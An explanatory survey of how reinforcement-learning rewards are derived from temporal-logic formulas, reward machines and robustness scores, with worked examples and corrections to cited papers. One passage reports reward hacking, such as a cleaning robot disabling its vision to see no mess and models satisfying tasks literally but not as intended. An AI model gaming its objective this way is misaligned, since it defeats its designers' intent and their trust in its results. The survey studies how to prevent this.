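# Reward functions from formal and grounded task specifications in reinforcement learning: the 2016–2017 work and its open problems

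## Rewards, specifications and the steps between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward therefore defines the task. Designing a reward for chess is easy, since a win can count as +1 and a loss as −1. Most tasks have no such score. People state them as rules, goals and commands, such as "never hit the table" or "bring the chair to the blue room", which someone has to turn into numbers. In 2016 and 2017, several research groups built systems that do this automatically from temporal logic formulas, small programs or English sentences.

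### A small task and its reward

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ below 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

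A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An agent that follows a policy receives a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, and its discounted return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn what its actions do by trying them, whereas a planning program has the transition probabilities in advance.

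The example from here on is the task of reaching a goal state, g, without touching a bad state, b, which might be a collision with a table. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) set this task in an environment small enough to work out by hand. The agent has two routes. The contact route passes through a bad state for one step and then always reaches the goal. The slippery route reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. Since the task allows no contact, the contact route never succeeds, and the slippery route is the right choice for every p below 1.

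A reward function meant to produce this choice might give +1 for reaching the goal and −c for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. The contact route has a return of 0.8 − c. On the slippery route the agent earns 0.8 with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it receives −c at every step forever, a discounted total of −5c. The slippery route's expected return is thus 0.8(1 − p) − 5pc. With p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the slippery route better, as it should be, but no penalty does once p reaches 0.2. At p = 0.3, raising c even widens the contact route's advantage, because the slippery route has an expected 1.5 discounted steps in a bad state, against 1 for the contact route.

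A sum of rewards measures the agent's expected discounted number of visits to each state, but success in this task depends on the probability that the agent never visits b.

### The same task as a formula

A specification states, in a language with fixed meaning, which behaviours count as doing the task. In the example, the specification is ¬b U g, read "not b until g". This is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 and software engineers use to state what a program must and must not do.

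The letters b and g are propositions, symbols that are true or false in each state. A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that are true there. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write it as L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states, AP is the set of all propositions and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. As the agent moves, the labelling function produces a sequence of these sets, and a formula is true or false of the whole sequence. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒) work as in ordinary logic. Four other operators deal with time.

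| Operator | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next, ○p | p is true at the following step | □(slot ⇒ ○□open): once a robot's gripper is at the toaster slot, it is open from the next step on |
| Always, □p | p is true now and at every later step | Cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole: □¬dropped |
| Eventually, ◇p | p is true now or at some later step | Mountain car, where a weak car must climb a hill: ◇top |
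| Until, p U q | q comes true at some step, and p is true at every step before it | Reach the goal and avoid the bad state on the way: ¬b U g |

Operators can be nested. In the taxi problem, another standard test, the agent must collect a passenger and then deliver them, which is written ◇(collected ∧ ◇delivered). Balancing a pendulum upright and keeping it there is ◇□upright. Manganaris and colleagues give a longer example that still fits in one line of LTL, in which a robot in an office building must keep revisiting two offices forever, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and stop by the break room at some point.

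The English readings of the operators leave out details that matter. The formula ¬b U g requires the agent to reach g without touching b first. A run that avoids b forever but never reaches g violates the formula, because "until" requires its second part to come true. A run that reaches g and touches b afterwards still satisfies it, since the ban on b ends at the goal. A designer who wants the ban to last has to write □¬b ∧ ◇g instead.

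When actions have uncertain results, a policy satisfies a formula only with some probability, called the satisfaction probability. For ¬b U g, this probability is 0 on the contact route and 1 − p on the slippery route, so an agent that maximises it correctly chooses the slippery route whenever p < 1.

### Five items and four links

Four steps connect a person's intention to an agent's behaviour: from the intention to a specification, from the specification to symbols tied to observations, from those symbols to a reward, and from the reward to learned behaviour. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

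1. **Writing** leads from the intention to the specification. The formula ¬b U g protects the table only if b covers it. If the designer meant "and don't break anything else either", no amount of learning will recover the omission.
2. **Grounding** ties the symbols to what sensors or a simulator deliver. In a simulation a few lines of code can check for contact with the table. On a physical robot the answer has to come from cameras and other instruments, and a labelling function that misses a light touch will pass a run that violated the task.
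3. **Reward construction** turns the grounded specification into numbers. The two routes show how this goes wrong: the task is clear and the labels are right, yet above p = 0.2 the policy with the highest return is the wrong policy.
4. **Learning** leads from the reward to the behaviour. A correct reward may still be too hard to learn from. If the agent earns something only on reaching g, it may wander for a long time before it receives any signal at all. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) still gives sparse reward as the reason why learning from formal specifications is difficult.

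Work on one link often assumes that the others hold. For instance, a proof that a reward matches its formula normally assumes an error-free labelling function.

### What was new in 2016 and 2017

The idea of deriving rewards from temporal logic was two decades old by then. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, which a reward on the present state cannot express. They attached values to temporal-logic formulas and gave an algorithm that converts such a problem into an ordinary MDP whose states carry enough history to determine the reward. Their formulas referred to the past, with operators such as "previously" and "since". For example, to reward an agent for achieving a condition right after a command, a designer rewards every state in which the condition is true and the command was given one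 step earlier.

Listing every state of the enlarged MDP takes a lot of computation, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), the same three authors therefore proposed a second method, which takes a compact description of the problem and adds variables that track the relevant history, without listing the states. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues put both methods and one of their own into a single software platform and compared them. They had in mind tasks such as having a care robot make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

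All of this was planning with known transition probabilities. The step to unknown environments also came shortly before 2016. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) converted an LTL formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels and tracks progress, and derived a reward from it for use where the transition probabilities were unknown. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) trained a system to map commands to rewards instead of fixed sequences of actions, so a command learned with one robot carried over to a robot with different actions.

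The groups of 2016 and 2017 extended an existing idea to richer logics, continuous movement and deep neural networks.

*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) uses a logic with explicit time limits and physical quantities. It adapts objectives written in that logic to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how much return each action will bring. Aksaray and colleagues knew of only a handful of earlier papers on unknown dynamics. Calin Belta of Boston University co-wrote both this paper and *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016). To the latter team's knowledge, theirs was the first use of temporal logic in reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions. They tested it on a robot arm that puts bread into a toaster. Littman and colleagues proposed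 geometric LTL (GLTL), whose operators expire at random, because no finite amount of experience is enough to learn how to satisfy some ordinary LTL formulas.

In *Programmable Agents*, Denil, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) wrote tasks as short declarative programs, for example that the hand should be near the red cube. A program with access to the true state of the simulation checks whether the task is satisfied and supplies the reward, while the agent, a deep network, must learn what "red" and "cube" refer to. In *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, Arumugam, Karamcheti, Tellex and colleagues at Brown University (2017) trained neural networks to translate English commands, from "go north a little bit" to "take the block to the blue room", into reward functions at the matching level of detail. Their system learns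 only this translation, and a planner with a model of the environment works out the behaviour.

### The case against writing rewards by hand

The groups had different reasons for the work. Denil and colleagues mainly wanted agents that could carry out new tasks without new training, and the Brown group wanted robots that follow people's commands quickly. The criticism of rewards themselves comes from the temporal-logic papers. Li and colleagues observed that experts usually craft rewards by hand, as rough heuristics for fairly simple tasks, and that a learning robot will exploit any errors in them. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which uses the term "reward hacking" for a solution that maximises the written objective but perverts the designer's intent, as when a cleaning robot switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess.

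*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found solutions nobody expected. Some are real discoveries. In others, the system did what the task literally specified but not what was intended, and large models trained on internet data did this too. The accounts are selected anecdotes, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is, but they establish that current systems still have it.

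Littman and colleagues objected that rewards are hard to specify even if agents never exploit them. Rewards work best when every outcome can be measured in one unit, such as time, money or energy, but it is hard to put a dollar value on a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor. Designers guess at the rewards, train the agent and adjust them based on the result, and they may have to start over if the environment changes. Sequences are also hard to specify. If the agent should go to a red cell and then to a green one, both cells need a positive reward, which gives the agent a reason to stop at either.

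From this they argued that rewards are an excellent way of controlling agents but a poor way of specifying behaviour independently of the environment, so something is needed in between. They compared the situation to programming, where the environment is the input, the reward function is the program and the policy is the output. A good program should work on every input. The formula ¬b U g does, but a hand-written reward for the two routes does not, since a penalty that is right at p = 0.1 is wrong at p = 0.3.

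Their example rules out only rewards that depend on the present state alone. If the agent's state also recorded whether it had already touched b, a designer could drop the penalty and give the +1 only for reaching g without earlier contact. The contact route would then have an expected reward of 0 and the slippery route 0.8(1 − p), which is higher for every p below 1.

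## Turning a temporal formula into a reward with memory

Writing the returns of the two routes in symbols shows when a penalty fails. With a penalty of c per step in a bad state, the contact route returns γ − c and the slippery route γ(1 − p) − pc/(1 − γ). The slippery route comes out ahead only if

c(1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ.

For a positive c, the left side is positive only while p stays below 1 − γ, so when γ is 0.8, every positive penalty fails once p reaches 0.2. A negative penalty would still work, but at p = 0.3, c has to be below −0.48. This would reward the agent for bumping into things, which Littman and colleagues expect to cause other problems. A higher γ lowers the threshold further. At γ = 0.99, every positive penalty fails once the slip probability reaches 0.01.

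In the paper, action a₁ is the contact route and action a₂ is the slippery route. Later, a₁ is given as the action that maximises satisfaction of the formula for every p, but this should be a₂.

### What the two routes rule out

Two repairs show that Littman and colleagues went too far in concluding that no reward function creates the right incentives at p = 0.3.

One option is to end the episode at the first bad state. The contact route then returns −c, and the slippery route returns γ(1 − p) − pc. The slippery route is better by (1 − p)(γ + c), which is positive for every p below 1 and every penalty c, including zero. Ending the episode is a crude form of memory, since nothing after the first contact can count.

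The other repair needs no memory. The bad state on the contact route and the bad state at the end of a slip are different states, so a designer can give a penalty of 1 in the first and none in the second. With γ = 0.8, the contact route then has a return of −0.2 and the slippery route 0.8(1 − p), so the routes are again in the right order at every p. But the designer has to know which bad state lies on which route, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to a new environment.

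So the example rules out a narrower class of rewards, those that give a bonus for reaching g and the same penalty for every step in any bad state. This class still matters most for the argument, because a designer could reuse such a reward in a new environment without looking at the map.

### Tasks that no reward on states expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney, Littman and colleagues later asked more generally which tasks a reward can express if it depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on history. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that some combination of task and environment has no suitable reward.

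One of their examples is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. Four policies are acceptable, and no reward on grid positions makes those four better than all the others, because a reward on states cannot make the right choice in one state depend on the choice in another. This is easier to see with two states and two actions, where the agent must use a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat an action are optimal as well.

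Such tasks are common, at least in very small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

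They also gave an algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the expected discounted visits. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and a linear program can solve a list of these inequalities in polynomial time. However, the visits depend on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know in advance.

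Another of their theorems supports the 2017 claim that rewards are hard to write independently of the environment. It proves that for some tasks, a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them. This is stronger support than the original two-route example, which does not establish the result because the second repair above works at every p.

How much a reward can express depends on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is just one deterministic policy that ignores history, some reward always makes it optimal. They prefer to require that the reward put all policies in the right order, because in a complex environment a learner rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. By that standard they found three large classes of task that rewards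 on states mostly cannot express:

- **Several objectives at once.** A single reward can only stand for a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. "Keep safety above this level, then go as fast as possible" is out of reach except in trivial cases.
- **Aversion to risk.** An agent may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this by bending the utility scale. For γ of at least 0.5, no second reward function can bend the returns of the first in this way over all conceivable trajectories. It can only stretch or shift them.
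- **Keeping options open.** "You should always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. For any one environment some reward expresses this, but no reward does so in all environments.

LTL does not help with the last class. As Skalse and Abate note, LTL formulas describe only what actually happens, so no LTL formula can require that it remain possible to return. Other temporal logics, such as computation tree logic, can express many such requirements.

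These results bear on the reward hypothesis, the view that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. According to Skalse and Abate, Pitis (2019), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), and Bowling and colleagues (2022) each add axioms to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice and prove that a preference has a matching reward if and only if it obeys them. The hypothesis thus holds for preferences that obey the axioms, but it is still an open question which real tasks satisfy them. Skalse and Abate consider the axioms difficult to use in practice.

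### From a GLTL formula to a small machine

Where the trouble is missing memory, the remedy is to derive the memory from the formula. Littman and colleagues turn a GLTL formula into a small MDP of its own, which they call a specification MDP. It has an initial state, an accepting state and a rejecting state, and longer formulas add states in between. At each step it reads which propositions are true and moves accordingly. Part of the movement is random, because each GLTL operator has a time window that closes with a fixed probability per step, the expiry probability μ. (One worked example in the paper uses μ for the opposite, the probability that the window stays open.)

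| Formula | Accepts when | Rejects when |
|---|---|---|
| ◇μ g | g is true | the window closes before g has come true |
| □μ g | the window closes and g has been true so far | g is false |
| ¬b Uμ g | g is true | b is true first, or the window closes first |

Three rules build larger machines out of smaller ones. For "not", the accepting and rejecting states swap. For "and", both machines run side by side, and the combined machine rejects as soon as one of them rejects and accepts once both have accepted. For nested operators, the inner formula's machine replaces the single proposition. If the inner machine of an "eventually" rejects, it restarts with probability 1 − μ, and the whole formula fails with probability μ.

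The product MDP combines this machine with the environment. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q a state of the machine. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state according to its usual transition probabilities, and the machine updates its own state from the labels there. The run ends when the machine reaches an accepting or rejecting state. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching an accepting state and 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. The construction doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities, so a learning agent can act in the real environment, update q from the labels it observes, and treat (s, q) as its state.

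The machine for ¬b Uμ g uses only its three basic states on the two routes. On the contact route, it rejects at the first step and the agent earns 0. On the slippery route, the agent first enters a state with neither label, where the window stays open with probability 1 − μ, and then reaches g. This route earns (1 − p)(1 − μ), which is above 0 for every p below 1.

The product is an ordinary MDP with an ordinary reward on its states, although Littman and colleagues describe GLTL as more expressive than rewards. They explain that the formula succeeds because it enlarges the state, so the reward can depend on whether the agent has already visited a bad state.

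Their larger illustration is a grid of coloured cells with the formula

(¬blue Uμ red) ∧ ◇μ(red ∧ ◇μ green).

The agent has to reach a red cell without entering a blue one and then go on to a green cell. It moves north, south, east or west, and each move has a 0.02 probability of going in an unintended direction, so the best policy keeps some distance from blue cells on the way to red. In one version, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The agent walks around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to green, because it is allowed to enter blue cells after reaching red.

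The machine has to track more than whether the agent has reached red. If the window for green closes too early, the outer "eventually" may still be open, and the agent then has to go back to red and try again. The grid has 25 states and the product has 98, though Littman and colleagues don't break down that count. They solved these product MDPs directly, so the grids demonstrate the translation but don't show how quickly an agent would learn the task.

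### Reward machines

GLTL is one of many specification languages, and developing a separate learning algorithm for each would be wasteful. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the reward machine as a common format into which all of these languages can be translated. A reward machine is a finite automaton with a fixed start state and, unlike a specification MDP, deterministic transitions. After each action, it reads the set of true propositions, moves to its next state and outputs a reward that may depend on its previous state.

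The translation has two steps. Existing software turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the histories that satisfy it. Attaching a reward to the accepting states then yields the reward machine. Camacho and colleagues use a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, where one task is to build a bridge. The agent has to gather both wood and iron, whichever comes first, and then use the factory:

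◇(wood ∧ ◇factory) ∧ ◇(iron ∧ ◇factory).

A machine for this formula needs five states: nothing collected, only wood, only iron, both, and finished. Using the factory with only wood doesn't change the state, because the agent still needs iron and will have to use the factory again once it has it. A reward based only on grid position could not distinguish the useful visit to the factory from the useless one.

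The same method works for regular expressions, LTL on finite sequences, several other languages and, in principle, a controlled subset of English. It covers only those formulas of full LTL that a finite stretch of behaviour can prove satisfied or violated, such as "always avoid zombies", which a single encounter violates, and "eventually reach the goal", which arrival satisfies. In the worst case the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though according to Camacho and colleagues the available tools work well in practice. The format also lets a designer combine rewards written in different languages.

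An agent learns with a reward machine in the same way as with a specification MDP, by treating the pair of environment state and machine state as its state. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) confirms that a policy that is optimal in the product of the environment and the machine is also optimal for the reward machine, for both discounted and average rewards. This result does not establish whether the reward machine is faithful to the formula.

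### Where discounting distorts the formula

Suppose the task is ◇g, to reach the goal eventually. One action reaches the goal at the next step with probability 0.95 and otherwise never. Another leads to a waiting room, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.01 at each step. The second action is the right choice because it satisfies the formula with probability 1. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.8, the first action has an expected return of 0.95 and the second about 0.04.

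A discount factor much closer to 1 would reverse the order. How close it has to be depends on the length of the wait, which a learner does not know in advance. Alur and colleagues proved that, for some sets of states and actions, every reward machine with discounting gives the wrong policy the highest return under some transition probabilities. Their proof does not require the machine to be finite, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. With small changes, it also applies to "always" formulas.

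Adding memory fixed the two-route example because the wrong route then earned nothing. But memory can't correct how a discounted reward ranks two routes when both sometimes succeed and one takes much longer.

GLTL avoids the theorem's result by changing the task. With an expiry probability of 0.2, the satisfaction probabilities of ◇μ g are 0.95 for the first action and about 0.04 for the second. These are the same as before, but the first action is now the correct one. Littman and colleagues acknowledge that their policies tend to prefer quick success. GLTL gives a designer who means "eventually, however long it takes" a different task, but one that an agent can learn from finite experience.

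Average reward avoids the distortion for simple formulas. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent has reached the goal, a run that gets there after a million steps averages 1 in the long run, and a run that never gets there averages 0. Alur and colleagues use this to translate reaching and avoiding exactly, with a machine that reads only labels.

### Behaviour that never ends

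Some formulas cannot be decided after any finite time. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its charging station (□◇charged), or a pendulum may have to eventually stay upright (◇□upright). At any point, the robot can still put off its next visit and the pendulum can still fall again. Such formulas require automata that read infinite sequences instead of ordinary finite automata. The properties these automata recognise, called ω-regular, include everything that LTL can express.

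Sadigh and colleagues' 2014 translation used a deterministic Rabin automaton. Such an automaton has a list of pairs, each with a good set and a bad set, and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues derived one reward function from each pair, with a positive reward for the good set, a negative reward for the bad set and zero elsewhere. They claimed that if some strategy satisfies the formula with certainty, one of these reward functions leads the agent to such a strategy, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough relative to the reward.

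The claim is false. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the method and a later extension can miss the optimal strategy and underestimate the satisfaction probability. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) repeats the conclusion that this translation fails.

Part of the difficulty is that acceptance depends on whether good events keep recurring, whereas a sum of rewards measures how often they occur. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that never meets a bad event and produces a good one every ten steps with a policy that, with probability one half, produces a good event at every step and otherwise fails altogether. If each good event earns a reward of 1, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second 0.5 in expectation, yet the first satisfies the formula with certainty and the second only half the time.

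Their own method uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead. A Büchi automaton has no bad sets and accepts a run if an accepting transition occurs infinitely often. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some formulas. Nondeterministic ones can, but they may require choices that are right only if certain events happen later. Limit-deterministic automata lie between the two, allowing free choices at first but behaving deterministically once an accepting transition has occurred. For ◇□upright, the only real choice is when to declare that the pendulum will stay up from then on. In the product, this declaration becomes an extra action for the agent, and if the pendulum falls afterwards, the run cannot be accepted.

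The agent is then rewarded for reaching a special state, and it tries to maximise its chance of getting there. Each time the run passes an accepting transition, it ends in that state with a small probability 1 − λ. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the state with certainty. A run with only a few probably doesn't, but the probability depends on λ. At λ = 0.99, a run with only ten accepting transitions still reaches it with probability 0.10, and a run with only a hundred does so with probability 0.63. The method is correct for every λ close enough to 1, but Alur and colleagues point out that how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In practice, users pick a large default value without knowing whether it is large enough.

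The closer λ is to 1, the longer the agent waits for its reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, name this as the main drawback because it requires long training episodes. Their improved version in effect discounts only at steps that give a reward, so the time between two accepting transitions does not reduce the reward. Another scheme, which Alur and colleagues also describe, uses one discount factor at accepting states and another, closer to 1, everywhere else. Both schemes give the agent more frequent rewards, but they are still correct only for parameters close enough to 1, and the learner doesn't know how close that is. Giving a fixed reward for each visit to an accepting state, with one discount factor below 1, is simpler but does not always lead to the optimal policy.

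Most researchers have since moved to Büchi automata. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still explains this move by saying that the Rabin condition is hard, perhaps impossible, to turn into a reward. That holds for rewards defined directly from the good and bad sets. But *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* notes that it is now fairly easy to convert a Rabin automaton into a suitable Büchi automaton, and a 2024 theorem gives a faithful reward starting from a Rabin automaton.

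### An exact translation with finite memory

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) showed that LTL can be translated to average reward in a way that always preserves the optimal policies, with no parameter to guess. The reward needs memory, but finite memory is enough. Alur and colleagues had left open whether such a translation existed.

The impossibility proof needs only two states. A car at home can stay there or drive to a petrol station and back, and its task is to visit the station exactly once. Suppose a reward without memory makes the correct behaviour optimal. A car that behaves correctly makes one trip and then stays at home forever, so its long-run average reward equals the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves has the same average, so it is also optimal, although it fails the task. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help, since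 nothing in the example is random. A machine that tracks whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step after the first visit and before any second.

The general construction takes the product of the environment and a Rabin automaton and looks for regions where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula by visiting every state in the region infinitely often. It then prescribes one action for each state of the region, chosen so that following the prescriptions satisfies the formula. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it complies, and nothing more once it deviates. The prescriptions are needed because an agent can stay in the region without satisfying the formula. For example, suppose the region has two states and the task is to visit the second infinitely often. If every step in the region earned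 1, an agent that stayed in the first state forever would collect the full reward.

This first version assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The full machine removes this assumption by recording every transition the agent has seen and computing the regions from that record. A newly discovered transition can change the regions, so the machine then also restores the reward of an agent that had deviated. A policy within ε of the best average reward is provably within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This matters because learners seldom find the exact optimum.

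Recording past transitions makes the full machine exponentially large, whereas the version with known transitions is about as large as the Rabin automaton. The construction also gives up something that Littman and colleagues wanted, because its machine has to read the environment's states and actions. Alur and colleagues had proved that no machine that reads only labels can translate □◇b into average reward for all environments. Any such machine has finitely many states, so in some environment it gives less reward to a policy under which b recurs forever but rarely than to a riskier policy under which b occurs often. The two theorems are compatible because only the formula carries over unchanged to any environment. The exact reward has to be generated anew for each set of states and actions, which a program can do without knowing the transition probabilities.

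Learning can still be slow when the reward matches the formula exactly, because with average rewards, as with LTL itself, an agent is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only in the limit.

### Clocks and raw observations

Recent extensions relax two other restrictions of reward machines, which track the order of events but not the time between them, and which require someone to write a labelling function.

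In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) add clocks to reward machines. A transition in a timed reward machine can require that a clock be above or below a given number, and can reset it. Before each action, the agent chooses how long to wait. In their version of the taxi problem, the machine gives a larger reward if the taxi waits before each move, as it should in heavy traffic, and sets a deadline of 14 time units for picking up the passenger. Waiting can also carry a penalty that depends on the state. In a small example with γ = 0.9, two runs take the same three actions and wait for the same total time. The run that does its last waiting in a state with a low penalty has a return of about 6.4, while the run that does it in a state with a high penalty has a return of about 5.1.

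With whole-number clocks, the product adds the clock readings to the state. The number of readings stays finite because the machine can treat all values above the largest number in its conditions as the same. With continuous time, Roy and colleagues either divide time into small steps or restrict the agent to waits very close to whole numbers. The second method often earned more reward in tasks that call for long waits. GLTL's time windows, by contrast, close at random, so the machine doesn't have to count steps, but a designer can't set a deadline of exactly 14 steps.

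*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the need for a labelling function. An ordinary reward machine reads labels such as "in the left office", and someone has to write code to produce them for each environment and task. In a symbolic reward machine, the conditions are formulas about the raw state, for instance that the x coordinate lies between two numbers. In the paper's office example, the robot earns 1 for reaching the left inner office, 2 for then reaching the right one and 10 for returning to its starting point. At each machine state, every possible observation must satisfy the conditions for exactly one transition. Given such a machine, Krug and Neider's version of Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the usual assumptions. In their experiments it did as well as methods that depend on labels, and a second algorithm learned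 the machine from the rewards the agent received.

Krug and Neider use only linear arithmetic, so their conditions compare weighted sums of the state's variables with fixed numbers. This suits a robot that knows its coordinates. For a robot that sees only camera images, the variables are pixel values, and no short inequality over them defines "in the left office".

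## Using the degree of satisfaction as the reward

An inequality such as "x is below 10" is either true or false, but x also lies some distance above or below 10. The robustness degree combines such distances into one number for a whole trajectory, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it. Used as a reward, this number is higher for a near miss than for a complete failure, whereas a reward of +1 for success gives both 0.

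### Computing the score

The calculation starts from predicates, which are inequalities of the form f(s) < c, where f(s) is a quantity measured in state s and c is a fixed limit. The robustness of a predicate is c − f(s), and the remaining rules combine these values according to the structure of the formula.

| Formula | Robustness degree |
|---|---|
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign flipped |
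| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ over time |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ over time |

Li and colleagues give the example "eventually s is below 10" on a trajectory where s is first 11 and then 5. The predicate has a robustness of 10 − 11 = −1 at the first step and 10 − 5 = 5 at the second. "Eventually" takes the larger value, so the trajectory satisfies the formula with a robustness of 5.

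"Until" combines these rules. For ¬b U g, each step's score is the smaller of the robustness of g at that step and the lowest robustness of ¬b at the steps before it. The robustness of the formula is the highest of these scores. Suppose a robot arm counts as being at the goal when it is within 0.2 metres of it, and the table is the forbidden region. Over three steps, the arm's distance from the goal is 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 metres, and its clearance from the table is 0.3, 0.05 and 0.4 metres. At the third step, g has a robustness of 0.1, but the smallest earlier clearance was 0.05, so the step scores 0.05. This is the highest score of the three steps, so it is also the score for the whole run. If the arm had gone 0.02 metres into the forbidden region at the second step, the run would have scored −0.02.

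The robustness degree scores a single trajectory, so when actions have uncertain results, a learner can maximise expected robustness, the average score over the trajectories that its policy produces. Expected robustness depends on how far each score is above or below zero, whereas the policy's satisfaction probability depends only on the fraction of trajectories that score above zero.

### Q-learning with deadlines

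Signal temporal logic (STL) uses predicates on physical quantities and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. For instance, "visit regions A and B every three minutes during a ten-minute mission" becomes □[0,7](◇[0,3]A ∧ ◇[0,3]B). The outer interval ends at minute 7 so that the last three-minute window ends with the mission at minute 10.

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) applied Q-learning to such formulas, as did a 2016 paper by Aksaray and largely the same team. Both papers compared an agent that maximises the probability of satisfaction with one that maximises expected robustness.

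Ordinary Q-learning fits neither objective. Both objectives depend on the agent's history, so the two papers define the state as the last few positions, just enough of them to evaluate the inner formula. This can make the state space much larger. In one of the 2016 tasks, an environment of 16 cells has 676 possible histories of three positions.

Q-learning also adds rewards up, whereas robustness takes a maximum or minimum over time. Jones and colleagues wait until an episode ends and then work backwards through it. For an "eventually" formula, the value of each step is the larger of the robustness there and the discounted value of the next step. Aksaray and colleagues keep the sum and use it to approximate the maximum:

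max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)).

The right side is never too low and is too high by at most (log n)/β. At each step, the agent then receives e^(βr) for an "eventually" formula and −e^(−βr) for an "always" formula, where r is the robustness of the inner formula. The experiments use β = 50.

This derivation contains a mistake. The rewards leave out the logarithm, and the proof assumes that the policy with the highest expected sum also has the highest expected logarithm of that sum, which is not true in general. In the version for satisfaction probability, the agent earns e^β for each step in the target region and 1 for each step elsewhere. Suppose one policy always visits the region for a single step, while another stays there for four steps half the time and otherwise never arrives. The second policy earns about twice as much but satisfies the formula only half the time.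 Yet for a seven-step task with β = 50, the theorem guarantees a satisfaction probability within about 0.04 of the best.

In the experiments, the agents trained on robustness still did at least as well in every task.

| Task | Training episodes | Satisfaction rate, trained on probability | Satisfaction rate, trained on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues: reach a blue region, then stay out of it for 4 time units | 300 | 1 | 1 |
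| Jones and colleagues: visit blue and green regions every 4 time units | 1,200 | 0 | 1 |
| Aksaray and colleagues: reach a corner region within 7 time units | 1,700 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Aksaray and colleagues: visit regions A and B every 2 time units | 2,000 | 0.732 | 0.936 |

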